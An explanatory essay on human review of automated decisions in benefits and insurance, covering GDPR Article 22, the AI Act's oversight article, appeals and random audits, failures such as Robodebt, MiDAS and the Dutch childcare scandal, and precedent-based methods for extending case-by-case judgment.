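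Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 because of low ratings. If the number was similar each year from 2018 to 2022, the total is about 630 drivers, and the fine is about €1.3 million per driver. Uber's figure seems to leave out temporary suspensions, which may have been far more common, and the authority hasn't published a total. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. If few drivers were affected, that is a better argument for reducing the fine than for finding no violation.

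The authority says that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026. A reduced fine would not be surprising, since PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or faced a legal challenge. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for drivers.

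### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, developers must instead design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used for public benefits, credit, recruitment and policing. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Under a separate article, organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

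Article 22 protects an individual from a particular decision, whereas Article 14 regulates a product. Article 14 applies even when a person makes every final decision, so it can improve the screen and the information that a reviewer works with. But it doesn't entitle anyone to have a person read their file. An agency could have a good override button and competent staff, and still leave 940,000 files unopened. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

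Article 14 probably wouldn't have covered the system that cut off Young either, because the AI Act isn't meant for software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a rule that ends a claim when a deadline passes. Article 22 doesn't exclude such software, but Indiana's use of state caseworkers would have raised the question of whether the decision was "solely" automated.

### The Digital Omnibus

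In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to both laws, known as the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as simplification.

The AI part became law first. It was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It postpones the obligations for high-risk uses such as benefits and recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, developers of these systems therefore don't yet have to comply with Article 14. The Commission argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready. That is reasonable for companies, but claimants and job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the protection.

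The GDPR part is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It also wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The Council, which represents the member states, has changed its position on how much of this to keep. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that by May a new draft had reintroduced a rewrite of the article but kept the "right not to be subject" wording. The new draft moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that can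 guide judges but isn't binding.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms that member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position then, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The original Article 22 remains in force until the two agree on a text.

Barczentewicz, who supports the reform, thinks the clarification about contracts was the most useful part of the Commission's rewrite. He has a point, because a person could in principle make almost any decision, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would almost never apply. He objects that the Council would instead let the European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, write the criteria. He thinks these regulators' broad interpretations made reform necessary.

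EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026) argues that the package goes well beyond simplification, weakens core safeguards and makes the law less certain. The danger for Article 22 is that companies could call automation necessary just because people are slow and expensive. The invented agency would need 500 reviewers to examine every renewal properly, and any large organization could produce a similar calculation. If such a calculation were enough, the exception would cover most of the decisions that Article 22 was meant to restrict.

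PPC Land suggests that Uber's conduct would have been analysed differently under the Commission's text. That may be right, but Uber would still have had to show that it needed to block drivers automatically, and it would still have had to offer them human intervention. The finding that it told drivers too little might well have stood.

### American clinicians and the British reform

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several states require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to cover treatment. Under an Arizona law passed in 2025, an insurer's medical director must individually review each refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That wording seems to forbid the practice, described by former Cigna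 employees, of signing refusals in batches without opening the files.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, also leaves refusals to a licensed clinician. It adds that the software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't base its conclusion only on group data. This comes close to requiring individual justice by law, though software can consider a patient's history and still assess it by what happened to similar patients.

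These laws are narrower than Article 22. They apply to refusals on medical grounds, so they may not help a patient whose claim fails because of a missing code. Federal law also prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover a large share of American workers.

The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened the general restriction in Article 22, which it inherited from the EU. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organization can let software make a significant decision alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restriction remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature doesn't count as involvement.

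The British approach is attractive for routine decisions because few people want to wait for an official to renew their benefits, and reviewers can concentrate on the cases people dispute. But the review comes after the decision, and a claimant who needs treatment this week may not be able to wait for it.

The special treatment of health data also puts strict limits on a system that considers a claimant's illness but not on one that ignores it and counts only missed interviews, even though the second system is more likely to make the mistake that Indiana made. The EU has a milder version of this problem, because Article 22 also sets extra limits for sensitive data.

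### Huq's alternative

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for it. People might be more accurate than machines. They might give the person affected a better chance to take part and hear reasons. Their decisions might be better reasoned or more attentive to the individual. Finally, machine decisions might harm people other than their subjects.

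Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right. Accuracy varies from task to task, human officials often give poor reasons or none, and people rely on generalizations too. He accepts that machines can be unfair or invade privacy, but thinks the remedy is usually to fix the machine. He proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

In statistics, a calibrated model's probabilities match what happens. If it gives 100 claimants a 95% chance of no longer qualifying, about 95 should turn out not to qualify. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment. His proposal would have a big advantage over a right to ask for human review, because correcting the software helps everybody, including people who never complain. It also fits the evidence on bail judges, most of whom made worse predictions when they overrode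 the algorithm. Supporters of the dignity argument would still want a person to take responsibility for grave decisions, however good the machine was.

Calibration alone wouldn't have protected people like Young. An agency could follow a perfectly calibrated model and still cut off 20 hospital patients whose files look the same as those of 980 people who no longer qualify. An official who phoned the claimants could do better, and so could software that asked them why they had missed the interview, though Huq could fairly reply that an official who only read the files would do no better than the model. Whether Huq's right would require an agency to ask claimants depends on how much a court included under fair procedure.

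Calibration also can't determine the threshold for stopping payments, so somebody has to choose it. A claimant who thinks the threshold is too harsh needs a political remedy more than a statistical one.

### Presence or deliberation

These laws ask for quite different things:

| Law | When a person must take part | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Before a significant decision, unless an exception applies | Consider the relevant data, with power to change the result |
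| Article 14 of the AI Act | While a high-risk system is in use, but not in each case | Be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| Arizona's law on medical refusals | Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | Review the case individually and use independent medical judgment |
| The UK's 2025 act | Usually after the decision, if the person asks | Be involved in a meaningful way |

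Arizona's law comes closest to requiring deliberation, because it calls for a doctor's independent judgment, which a doctor can't exercise without considering the patient's case. Regulators read Article 22 as requiring more than a person's presence, but a reviewer could read all the relevant data and then apply the rule rigidly. Case-by-case deliberation also requires freedom to depart from the rule, and none of these laws gives officials that freedom if the benefit rules don't allow exceptions.

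None of them sets a minimum time either. Suppose the invented agency's software proposes to stop payments in 80,000 cases a year, and a new law requires a person to examine every one. The 30 reviewers have 45,000 hours a year, or just under 34 minutes per case. With 200,000 cases, they would have 13.5 minutes each. The agency would comply with the law in both situations, at least on paper, but its reviewers would have no time left for wrongful payments or random checks.

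Courts can examine how much a human reviewer actually contributed to a decision. In a separate case in 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the dismissals of drivers suspected of fraud, but the court wasn't persuaded that the staff's part was much more than symbolic. However, a judge can rule on this only if somebody brings a case, and thoughtless review is much harder to prove than a complete lack of review.

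German social security law requires less of officials but deals more directly with what happened to Young. It allows software to issue a decision alone if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must still consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated procedure would otherwise miss. Under that rule, Young's phone call from hospital should have been enough to make someone consider her case.

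## Finding missed errors through appeals and audits

The invented agency still gets about 24,900 renewals wrong every year after its software and reviewers have finished. Nearly 18,000 of those mistakes are in files that nobody opened. To find mistakes, the agency can wait for the people affected to appeal, or it can audit closed files itself.

### Deliberation on request

An appeal is case-by-case deliberation that happens only when someone asks for it. This saves the agency effort because claimants pick out the decisions to review. If one in ten of the 24,900 people still wrongly treated appeals, and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects about 2,000 mistakes. If another 1,500 people appeal against correct decisions, there are about 4,000 appeals in all. At two hours per appeal, the agency spends about four hours on each mistake it corrects, compared with almost seven when its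 reviewers work through flagged files.

Nearly 23,000 mistakes remain. To appeal, a person has to know that the decision was wrong, understand the reason well enough to answer it, and have the time and health to object. Many patients don't know they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Fewer than 1% of people whose marketplace insurers refused a claim in 2023 appealed, which PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* attributes to a process that was too long or too confusing. A right to an explanation, like the one in European law, helps people understand the reason but doesn't help someone too ill to write a letter. A council on ageing represented Omega Young, but her appeal still succeeded too late.

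People also don't appeal against mistakes in their favour. If half of the hypothetical agency's 24,900 mistakes are payments to people who no longer qualify, appeals would correct only about 1,000 mistakes at the same rates of appeal and success.

### How often patients appeal, and how often they win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest full counts:

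| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for prior authorization | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Never appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of refusals |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer but less complete figures. In 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. The overturn rate was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in marketplace plans. The 2025 figures cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests, so they don't show that refusals rose from 7.7% to 12%. Insurers had to publish only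 percentages, which don't show how many patients appealed.

The overturn rate is even higher for some kinds of care. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests to admit a patient to a skilled nursing facility, usually after a hospital stay. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals and won 95% of the appeals, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The inspector general, who audits the US health department, concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and was also worried about the refusals that nobody appealed.

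### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, so a figure like 80.7% doesn't mean that insurers get four out of five refusals wrong. Two invented offices, which both hear appeals and decide every one correctly, show how little the overturn rate reveals about people who don't appeal.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
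| Refusals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 6,000 | 46,000 |

Office B makes five times as many mistakes as Office A, but their appeal statistics are identical because 40% of the people Office A wrongly refuses will appeal, compared with 8% at Office B.

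The same reasoning sets limits on the error rate in real data. In 2024, 11.5% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals were appealed, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or 9.3% of all refusals. Suppose the overturned refusals were mistakes and the ones upheld on appeal were correct. The error rate was then 9.3% if every unappealed refusal was correct, and 97.8% if every unappealed refusal was wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeal figures are compatible with both.

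A successful appeal doesn't prove the insurer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have left something out of the first request. An executive at Duly Health and Care, a large medical practice in Illinois, told the Los Angeles Times that about 60% of the refusals overturned on appeal there had come from administrative errors such as missing records.

The overturn rate also depends on who hears the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully the first time. KFF notes that marketplace plans have no automatic outside review. That may partly explain why patients in those plans win appeals less often. If so, a low overturn rate can reflect a weak appeals process rather than good decisions.

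### Appeals written by AI

AI tools remove much of the effort of appealing. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas repeatedly refused to pay for a liver transplant for Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with bile duct cancer. Her husband thought there was nothing left to try. She then appealed with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to draft appeal letters, and got her new liver in May 2026. Nobody can tell from one case whether the letter made the difference, but making appeals easier to write probably matters a lot to people who would otherwise give up.

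If tools like this raised the share of wrongly treated people who appeal to the invented agency from 10% to 30%, the agency would correct about 6,000 mistakes a year through appeals instead of 2,000. The higher figure is roughly as many as its reviewers fix. The Medicare Advantage counts show no such jump yet. Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and 11.7% in 2023, and the share stayed about the same in 2024.

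But somebody has to read the appeals. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the complexity of each one, and public bodies report both. A judge in Washington state told Law360 (*Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*) that a person without a lawyer used to file one or two motions and can now file ten in 20 minutes. In Britain, the head of an association of council lawyers told the Guardian that a typical complaint to a council has grown from about two pages to about twenty, according to a summary in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). Councils get no extra money when complaints increase. According to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*, South Africa's financial ombud receives 150-page complaints, some of which cite court cases that don't exist. Her staff still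 have to check the citations, and the banks and insurers now use AI to reply.

One American doctor has AI make his appeal letters four times longer to take up more of the insurer's time, according to GZERO Media's *Your new insurance advocate is AI*.

Most of this evidence is testimony from people who are tired of reading long letters, and the numbers are harder to interpret. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a broad rise over three years, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed how much of it is due to AI. In American federal courts, filings by people without lawyers, not counting prisoners, rose 62% between 2019 and 2025, but that period starts three years before ChatGPT came out. The growth may also continue. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services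 with AI generated communications* reports that in 87% of the cases it describes, people had AI write the text and then submitted it by hand. The researchers found no AI agents filing requests on their own.

At the invented agency, 4,000 appeals of two hours each take 8,000 hours. If AI doubled both the number of appeals and the time each one takes, appeals would take 32,000 hours, or 71% of the reviewers' time for the year. If the extra appeals succeeded as often as the old ones, the agency would correct about 4,000 mistakes at eight hours each, which is slightly more time per mistake than checking flagged files takes. If none of the extra appeals succeeded, it would spend 16 hours on each mistake it corrected.

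Limiting how many appeals a person can send doesn't make each one shorter. Some organizations are considering word limits or forms with set questions, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*. A short form with questions about what the agency got wrong, and what would show it, seems the best of these ideas because it also helps a sick claimant who has never used a chatbot. Fees would again deter frivolous appeals, but they are a worse option because they would exclude people with little money, who are most of a benefits agency's claimants.

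### Three faults that outlasted the appeals

Even a heavily used appeals system can leave a bad rule in place. Appeals broke down in different ways in three of the best-documented failures of automated government.

#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the scheme divided her annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year and concealed it while claiming. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old.

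In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

The fault was in the rule and could be found without statistics. The royal commission on the scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law. The government started the scheme anyway in 2015 and continued the practice until November 2019.

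Some people appealed their Robodebt debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that an average income could not prove a debt by itself. The department didn't challenge his decision at the tribunal's higher level, where rulings were published, so the next claimant had no way of knowing that anyone had won. It kept averaging other people's incomes. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, treats Robodebt as a plain failure to respect the norms of administrative justice. Carney applied those norms, but he could protect only the people whose cases came before him. The government stopped averaging when a test case reached the Federal Court, and it conceded that case.

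#### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within ten days, it could find that she had committed fraud, without anyone looking at her file. The penalty could be four times the money in dispute.

The agency stopped making these automatic findings in 2015, after almost two years, and finished reviewing them in 2017. It reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of some 22,600 that involved staff, so human involvement reduced the error rate but left it very high. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* gives a figure of 93%, which matches an earlier review of about 22,000 of the automatic findings. It also says that the state eventually paid $20 million.

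Again the rule was at fault, because it treated a mismatch or an unanswered letter as proof of dishonesty. Appeals did little to expose the problem because many people didn't know they had anything to appeal. The agency often sent the questionnaires to online accounts that recipients had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and recipients had only 30 days to object to the finding. Some first heard of the finding when the state seized their wages or tax refunds.

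#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents an advance towards childcare, and parents had to pay a share themselves. If a parent couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the office could demand the whole year's benefit back, which might be tens of thousands of euros. It also used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

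This scandal involved both kinds of fault. The all-or-nothing rule was far too harsh for everyone it applied to, and officials also wrongly suspected particular families, often without telling them what they had allegedly done.

Parents in this case appealed and lost. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. The national ombudsman had reported in 2017 that the tax office treated 232 families too harshly after stopping their benefits in 2014. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a report published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed the judges as well as ministers, parliament and the tax office. The cabinet resigned the next month, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

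A court that applies the same rule as the agency will usually reach the same result, however carefully it considers each file. The agency may then take its victories as evidence that the rule is sound.

### Auditing at random

In a random audit, reviewers check closed files chosen at random, whether or not anyone complained. This is how to find errors in the cases of people who never appeal.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined a sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's coverage rules, and panels of three doctors decided the cases in which treatment appeared medically necessary. The auditors estimated that 13% of the week's refusals, or about 1,600, were for care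 that met the rules.

Within three months, the insurers had reversed less than a quarter of these wrongful refusals, including every one in the sample that a patient or doctor had appealed. The rest had not been appealed. Because the sample was small, the true error rate could be about four percentage points higher or lower, and the sample comes from one week seven years ago. But it still gives a much narrower range for the error rate than the appeal figures do.

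The invented agency can do the same with the 5,000 files it draws from those its software didn't flag. If 95 of these decisions are wrong, the error rate is 1.9%. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of files. Here it comes to about 0.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.3%. Among the 940,000 files that nobody opened, that means some 18,000 mistakes, and probably between 14,000 and 21,000. The audit doesn't show whose they are.

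The margin of error hardly depends on the total number of files. A sample of 5,000 would be almost as precise for ten million renewals as for one million, so auditing takes less work per case as the volume grows, while hearing appeals does not.

However, the estimate depends on how accurately people check the files. The agency's ordinary reviewers miss some mistakes and create others, and they would change about 146 of the 5,000 decisions. If the agency treated that as the true number of mistakes in the sample, it would estimate an error rate of 2.9% and more than 27,000 hidden mistakes. The agency needs a panel with ample time to judge the sample. If that took three hours of staff time per file instead of 45 minutes, the same budget would cover only 1,250 files, and the margin of error would double to about 0.8 percentage points.

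An audit also needs the right standard. Auditors who checked only whether Robodebt had divided each income by 26 correctly would have found hardly any mistakes.

The inspector general's auditors faced a milder version of this problem. Some insurers had refused scans because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Medicare's own rules don't require one, but the official guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell whether insurers were allowed to add that requirement. The invented agency's panel judges whether each decision should be reversed, which is a better test than whether the software followed its instructions.

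### What each can repair

| At the invented agency | Appeals | Random audit of 5,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| People whose own decision it corrects | About 2,000 | At most about 95 |
| Mistakes in the claimant's favour | Hardly ever found | Found as readily as any others |
| Estimate of all the remaining mistakes | None | About 18,000, give or take 3,500 |
| Faults in the rule | Found if staff look for patterns in the appeals that succeed | Found if auditors question the rule as well as its application |

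An audit corrects few decisions directly, but it can lead the agency to a fault that affects thousands. When the inspector general's auditors asked one insurer about an unpaid $108 claim for physical therapy, the insurer discovered that its software had failed to send such claims to a person, and that the same error might have affected 163 others.

Suppose 20 of the 95 mistakes in the invented agency's sample involve people who are paid weekly, because the software miscalculates their income in months with five paydays. That implies about 3,800 such mistakes among the unopened files. The agency can correct the formula, run it again for everyone who is paid weekly, and fix all of these mistakes without waiting for an appeal. It could do the same after an appeal, if the official who hears it is responsible for finding out who else the fault affects. Australia's department had an opportunity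 to correct its mistakes this way in March 2017.

Auditing a random sample of decisions works much less well for people in unusual circumstances, such as a few claimants who were in hospital, because the sample will probably miss all of them. They depend on an appeal, but a patient who is too ill to answer the agency's first letter may also be too ill to appeal when the agency ends her benefits.

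## Reusing judgments made in earlier cases

Terry Carney ruled that an average income can't prove a debt. His reasoning applied equally to thousands of other Robodebt cases, but the department kept averaging incomes. An agency could instead treat a judgment like his as a precedent, an earlier case that guides or constrains decisions in new ones. It would deliberate carefully on a limited set of cases, then decide the rest by how closely they resemble those.

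Suppose the invented agency has panels of five people spend two hours on each of 500 cases. That takes 5,000 person-hours, or 11% of its annual review time. If the agency could then match each of its million renewals to the right precedents, every claimant would benefit from the panels' thinking.

### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a method with three steps:

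1. **Retrieve past cases.** Software turns the text of each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select the precedents.** A person or a language model marks each of the 15 as a precedent for the new case, or as one that doesn't apply because of some important difference. Nobody has to explain the choice.
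3. **Form a judgment.** The new case gets the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the closest precedent on either side settles it.

They compared this with the usual approach, in which a person or a language model reads a list of written rules and decides. In one task, 35 users of three communities on the discussion site Reddit decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the other, 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. A decision about a comment counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating counted as accurate if it matched the average rating from an earlier group of people with similar experience of toxic posts.

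| Whose decisions they had to match | Gain for people, in percentage points | Gain for the language model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators of r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's quarrels | 3.3 (could be chance) | 10.6 (could be chance) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been the target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
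| Raters who had been the target of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains, but the experiment was small. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and the r/Coronavirus result for people comes from a single batch. The rules were also at a disadvantage in the toxicity task. Both groups of raters had the same guidelines but rated comments differently, so the guidelines couldn't show what each group thought, as past ratings did. Past ratings have that advantage when nobody has written down a group's standards, though better rules might have narrowed the gap.

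A bigger problem for a benefits agency is that accuracy here means matching what the moderators did, whether or not they were right. An agency that had always cut off benefits to hospital patients who missed interviews could get a perfect score by continuing to do so.

Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for their own decisions after seeing the precedents. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The gain in accuracy appeared only when the selected precedents determined the decision. This is awkward for using precedents to extend case-by-case deliberation, because such deliberation includes freedom to depart from the agency's usual practice. However, a participant who departed from a bad precedent for a good reason would have counted as wrong.

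The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people who decided freely after seeing the precedents beat the rules by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of ambiguous comments explains its unusual results. They couldn't test free decisions by the language model, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, because the precedents wouldn't all fit into one prompt. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so somebody could now run that test.

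### Building a stock of cases

Moderators accumulate thousands of past decisions, but an agency may have few it would want to copy. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build a set of precedents from scratch. Their example is how an AI system should respond to requests for legal advice.

The researchers began with 33 "seed" cases, many of them questions posted on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data asked for a legal strategy. In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who considered five kinds of response, from refusing to answer to giving specific advice. The experts explained which responses were appropriate and which facts their judgments depended on. For the game company, these included whether any users were children and what its advertisers did with the data.

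GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each case by varying one of these facts. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected data separately, and in a third they shared data with the company. Members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each response was, and correct any versions that made no sense. The cases and ratings would form the repository.

Feng and colleagues ran the workshops and gave examples of the generated cases, but they reported no public ratings and didn't test whether the repository improves an AI system's answers. Their work shows that experts can list the facts that matter to them and that a language model can vary those facts, but not yet that the resulting precedents lead to good decisions.

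### When two precedents conflict

The hardest part of using precedents is knowing which similarities matter. Suppose the invented agency's panels have decided two cases. A father missed his interview because he was with his daughter in the hospital, and the panel continued his payments. A warehouse worker missed hers because she had accepted an extra shift, and the panel stopped her payments.

A third claimant works nights in a care home. The colleague who should have relieved her didn't arrive, so she stayed rather than leave twelve frail residents alone. She missed her interview and got paid for the extra hours.

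| | Somebody depended on the claimant | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | Father at the hospital: payments continue | No precedent |
| Paid | Care worker: undecided | Warehouse worker: payments stop |

The care worker keeps her payments if the deciding factor is that somebody depended on her, as with the father, but loses them if it is that she was earning money, as with the warehouse worker. The two precedents differ in both respects, so comparing them can't reveal which difference explains the panels' decisions.

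Chen and Zhang's method would still produce an answer. The software might place the warehouse case closer to the care worker's, since her file and the warehouse file both mention shifts and pay. If a reviewer marked both earlier cases as precedents, the vote would be tied one to one, and the closer case would decide it. The care worker would then lose her benefits because of the wording of her file.

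The agency could do better by borrowing from Feng and colleagues and asking a panel about the missing combination, an unpaid absence when nobody depended on the claimant. An example would be a man who missed his interview to watch a football match. If the panel would stop his payments too, then whether somebody depended on the claimant is enough to explain all three decisions, and whether the absence was paid isn't. That supports continuing the care worker's payments but doesn't prove they should continue, because someone could consistently hold that an absence is excusable only if it is both unpaid and for another person's sake.

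### Whether cases need principles

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about what precedents can settle by themselves. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) starts with H. L. A. Hart, the leading legal positivist of the last century. Positivists hold that law is what a society's recognized lawmakers have laid down, whether or not it is morally good. Hart's best-known example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack, or a military truck to be mounted as a memorial.

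In Hart's account, officials start with a rule and should simply apply it where its meaning is clear. Where it is unclear, they have to choose, considering the rule's purpose, and each choice then guides later ones. Under a rule that excuses claimants with "good cause", for example, a patient in intensive care would clearly qualify. The care worker is a borderline case, so the panel's decision about her would make the rule a little more specific.

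Cass Sunstein argues that people who disagree about justice can often agree about what to do in a particular case. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. One panel member may care most about the residents' safety, and another may think the state shouldn't penalize people for working, but both can vote to continue the care worker's payments. The medical research commission that inspired modern casuists likewise agreed on cases but not on reasons. Sunstein thinks such agreements help people with different values live under the same law.

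Sunstein admits that comparing cases can't establish which similarities are relevant. Any case is "similar in infinite ways to everything else", so a judge must already have some view of which similarities matter. But he thinks judges who start from grand principles do worse. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize a woman against her will. In Sunstein's view, Justice Holmes reasoned from the public welfare in general and used analogies only to support the result, and carefully comparing the case with all the relevant precedents would have constrained him more.

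Ronald Dworkin held that precedents mean little without principles. Suppose a father takes off his hat in church so that his son will learn to do the same. The boy can't tell from watching which part of the performance to copy. Dworkin thought that the value behind a practice, such as courtesy, gives it meaning. Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that a Dworkinian judge applies two tests. The first, fit, rules out any interpretation that can't account for the most important past decisions. The second selects, from the remaining interpretations, the one that shows the law in its best moral light.

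In the care worker's case, two interpretations fit the earlier decisions. One is that paid absences are never excused, and the other is that an absence is excused when somebody depended on the claimant. The second seems morally better, because the first would pressure her to abandon twelve people. But another judge might prefer the first because it treats all workers alike. Dworkin conceded that balancing such considerations becomes "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis", and that is a poor basis for consistent decisions by 30 reviewers.

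Dworkin seems right that the two precedents can't settle this case without some principle. But the principle can be as modest as "nobody should lose benefits for refusing to leave a helpless person alone". People who disagree about much else could accept that, which is close to what Sunstein had in mind.

Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, wants AI systems to use both written principles and cases. He compares models trained on written principles to Dworkin's judge, and models guided by cases to Sunstein's. If a model has only the word "fair" to go on, it will interpret the word according to its training data, in ways its developers can't easily predict, while a model with only cases may apply them to new situations that resemble them in the wrong respects.

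Under Caputo's proposal, people would first choose or write principles. A language model would generate situations to which each principle might apply, and people would say which applications they accept. If people who had chosen different principles agreed about a situation, their shared judgment would become a fixed point for later decisions. Higher-ranking principles would settle conflicts, for instance by protecting minorities when the majority's view would harm them. Nobody has shown that this works better than principles or cases alone, and Caputo says it needs experiments.

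### Who chooses the cases

Whoever chooses the precedents has a lot of influence over later decisions. Caputo objects to letting experts decide which facts to vary, because they exclude other possibilities before the public sees anything. He would have the language model explore variations without their guidance.

That solves one problem but may make another worse. Caputo himself warned in 2024 that models may produce mostly typical examples, even though the unusual ones matter most. An expert on disability might think of a barrier that neither the model nor the public would notice. The agency should probably keep the experts and add cases from other sources, such as successful appeals and random audits.

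Feng and colleagues point out that a case may make a weak precedent if it is ambiguous or people don't much care about the outcome. Leaving such cases out is sensible when building a clear set of examples. But if the agency leaves out every case on which its panels disagree, it will have no precedent for the man who missed three interviews for reasons nobody can verify.

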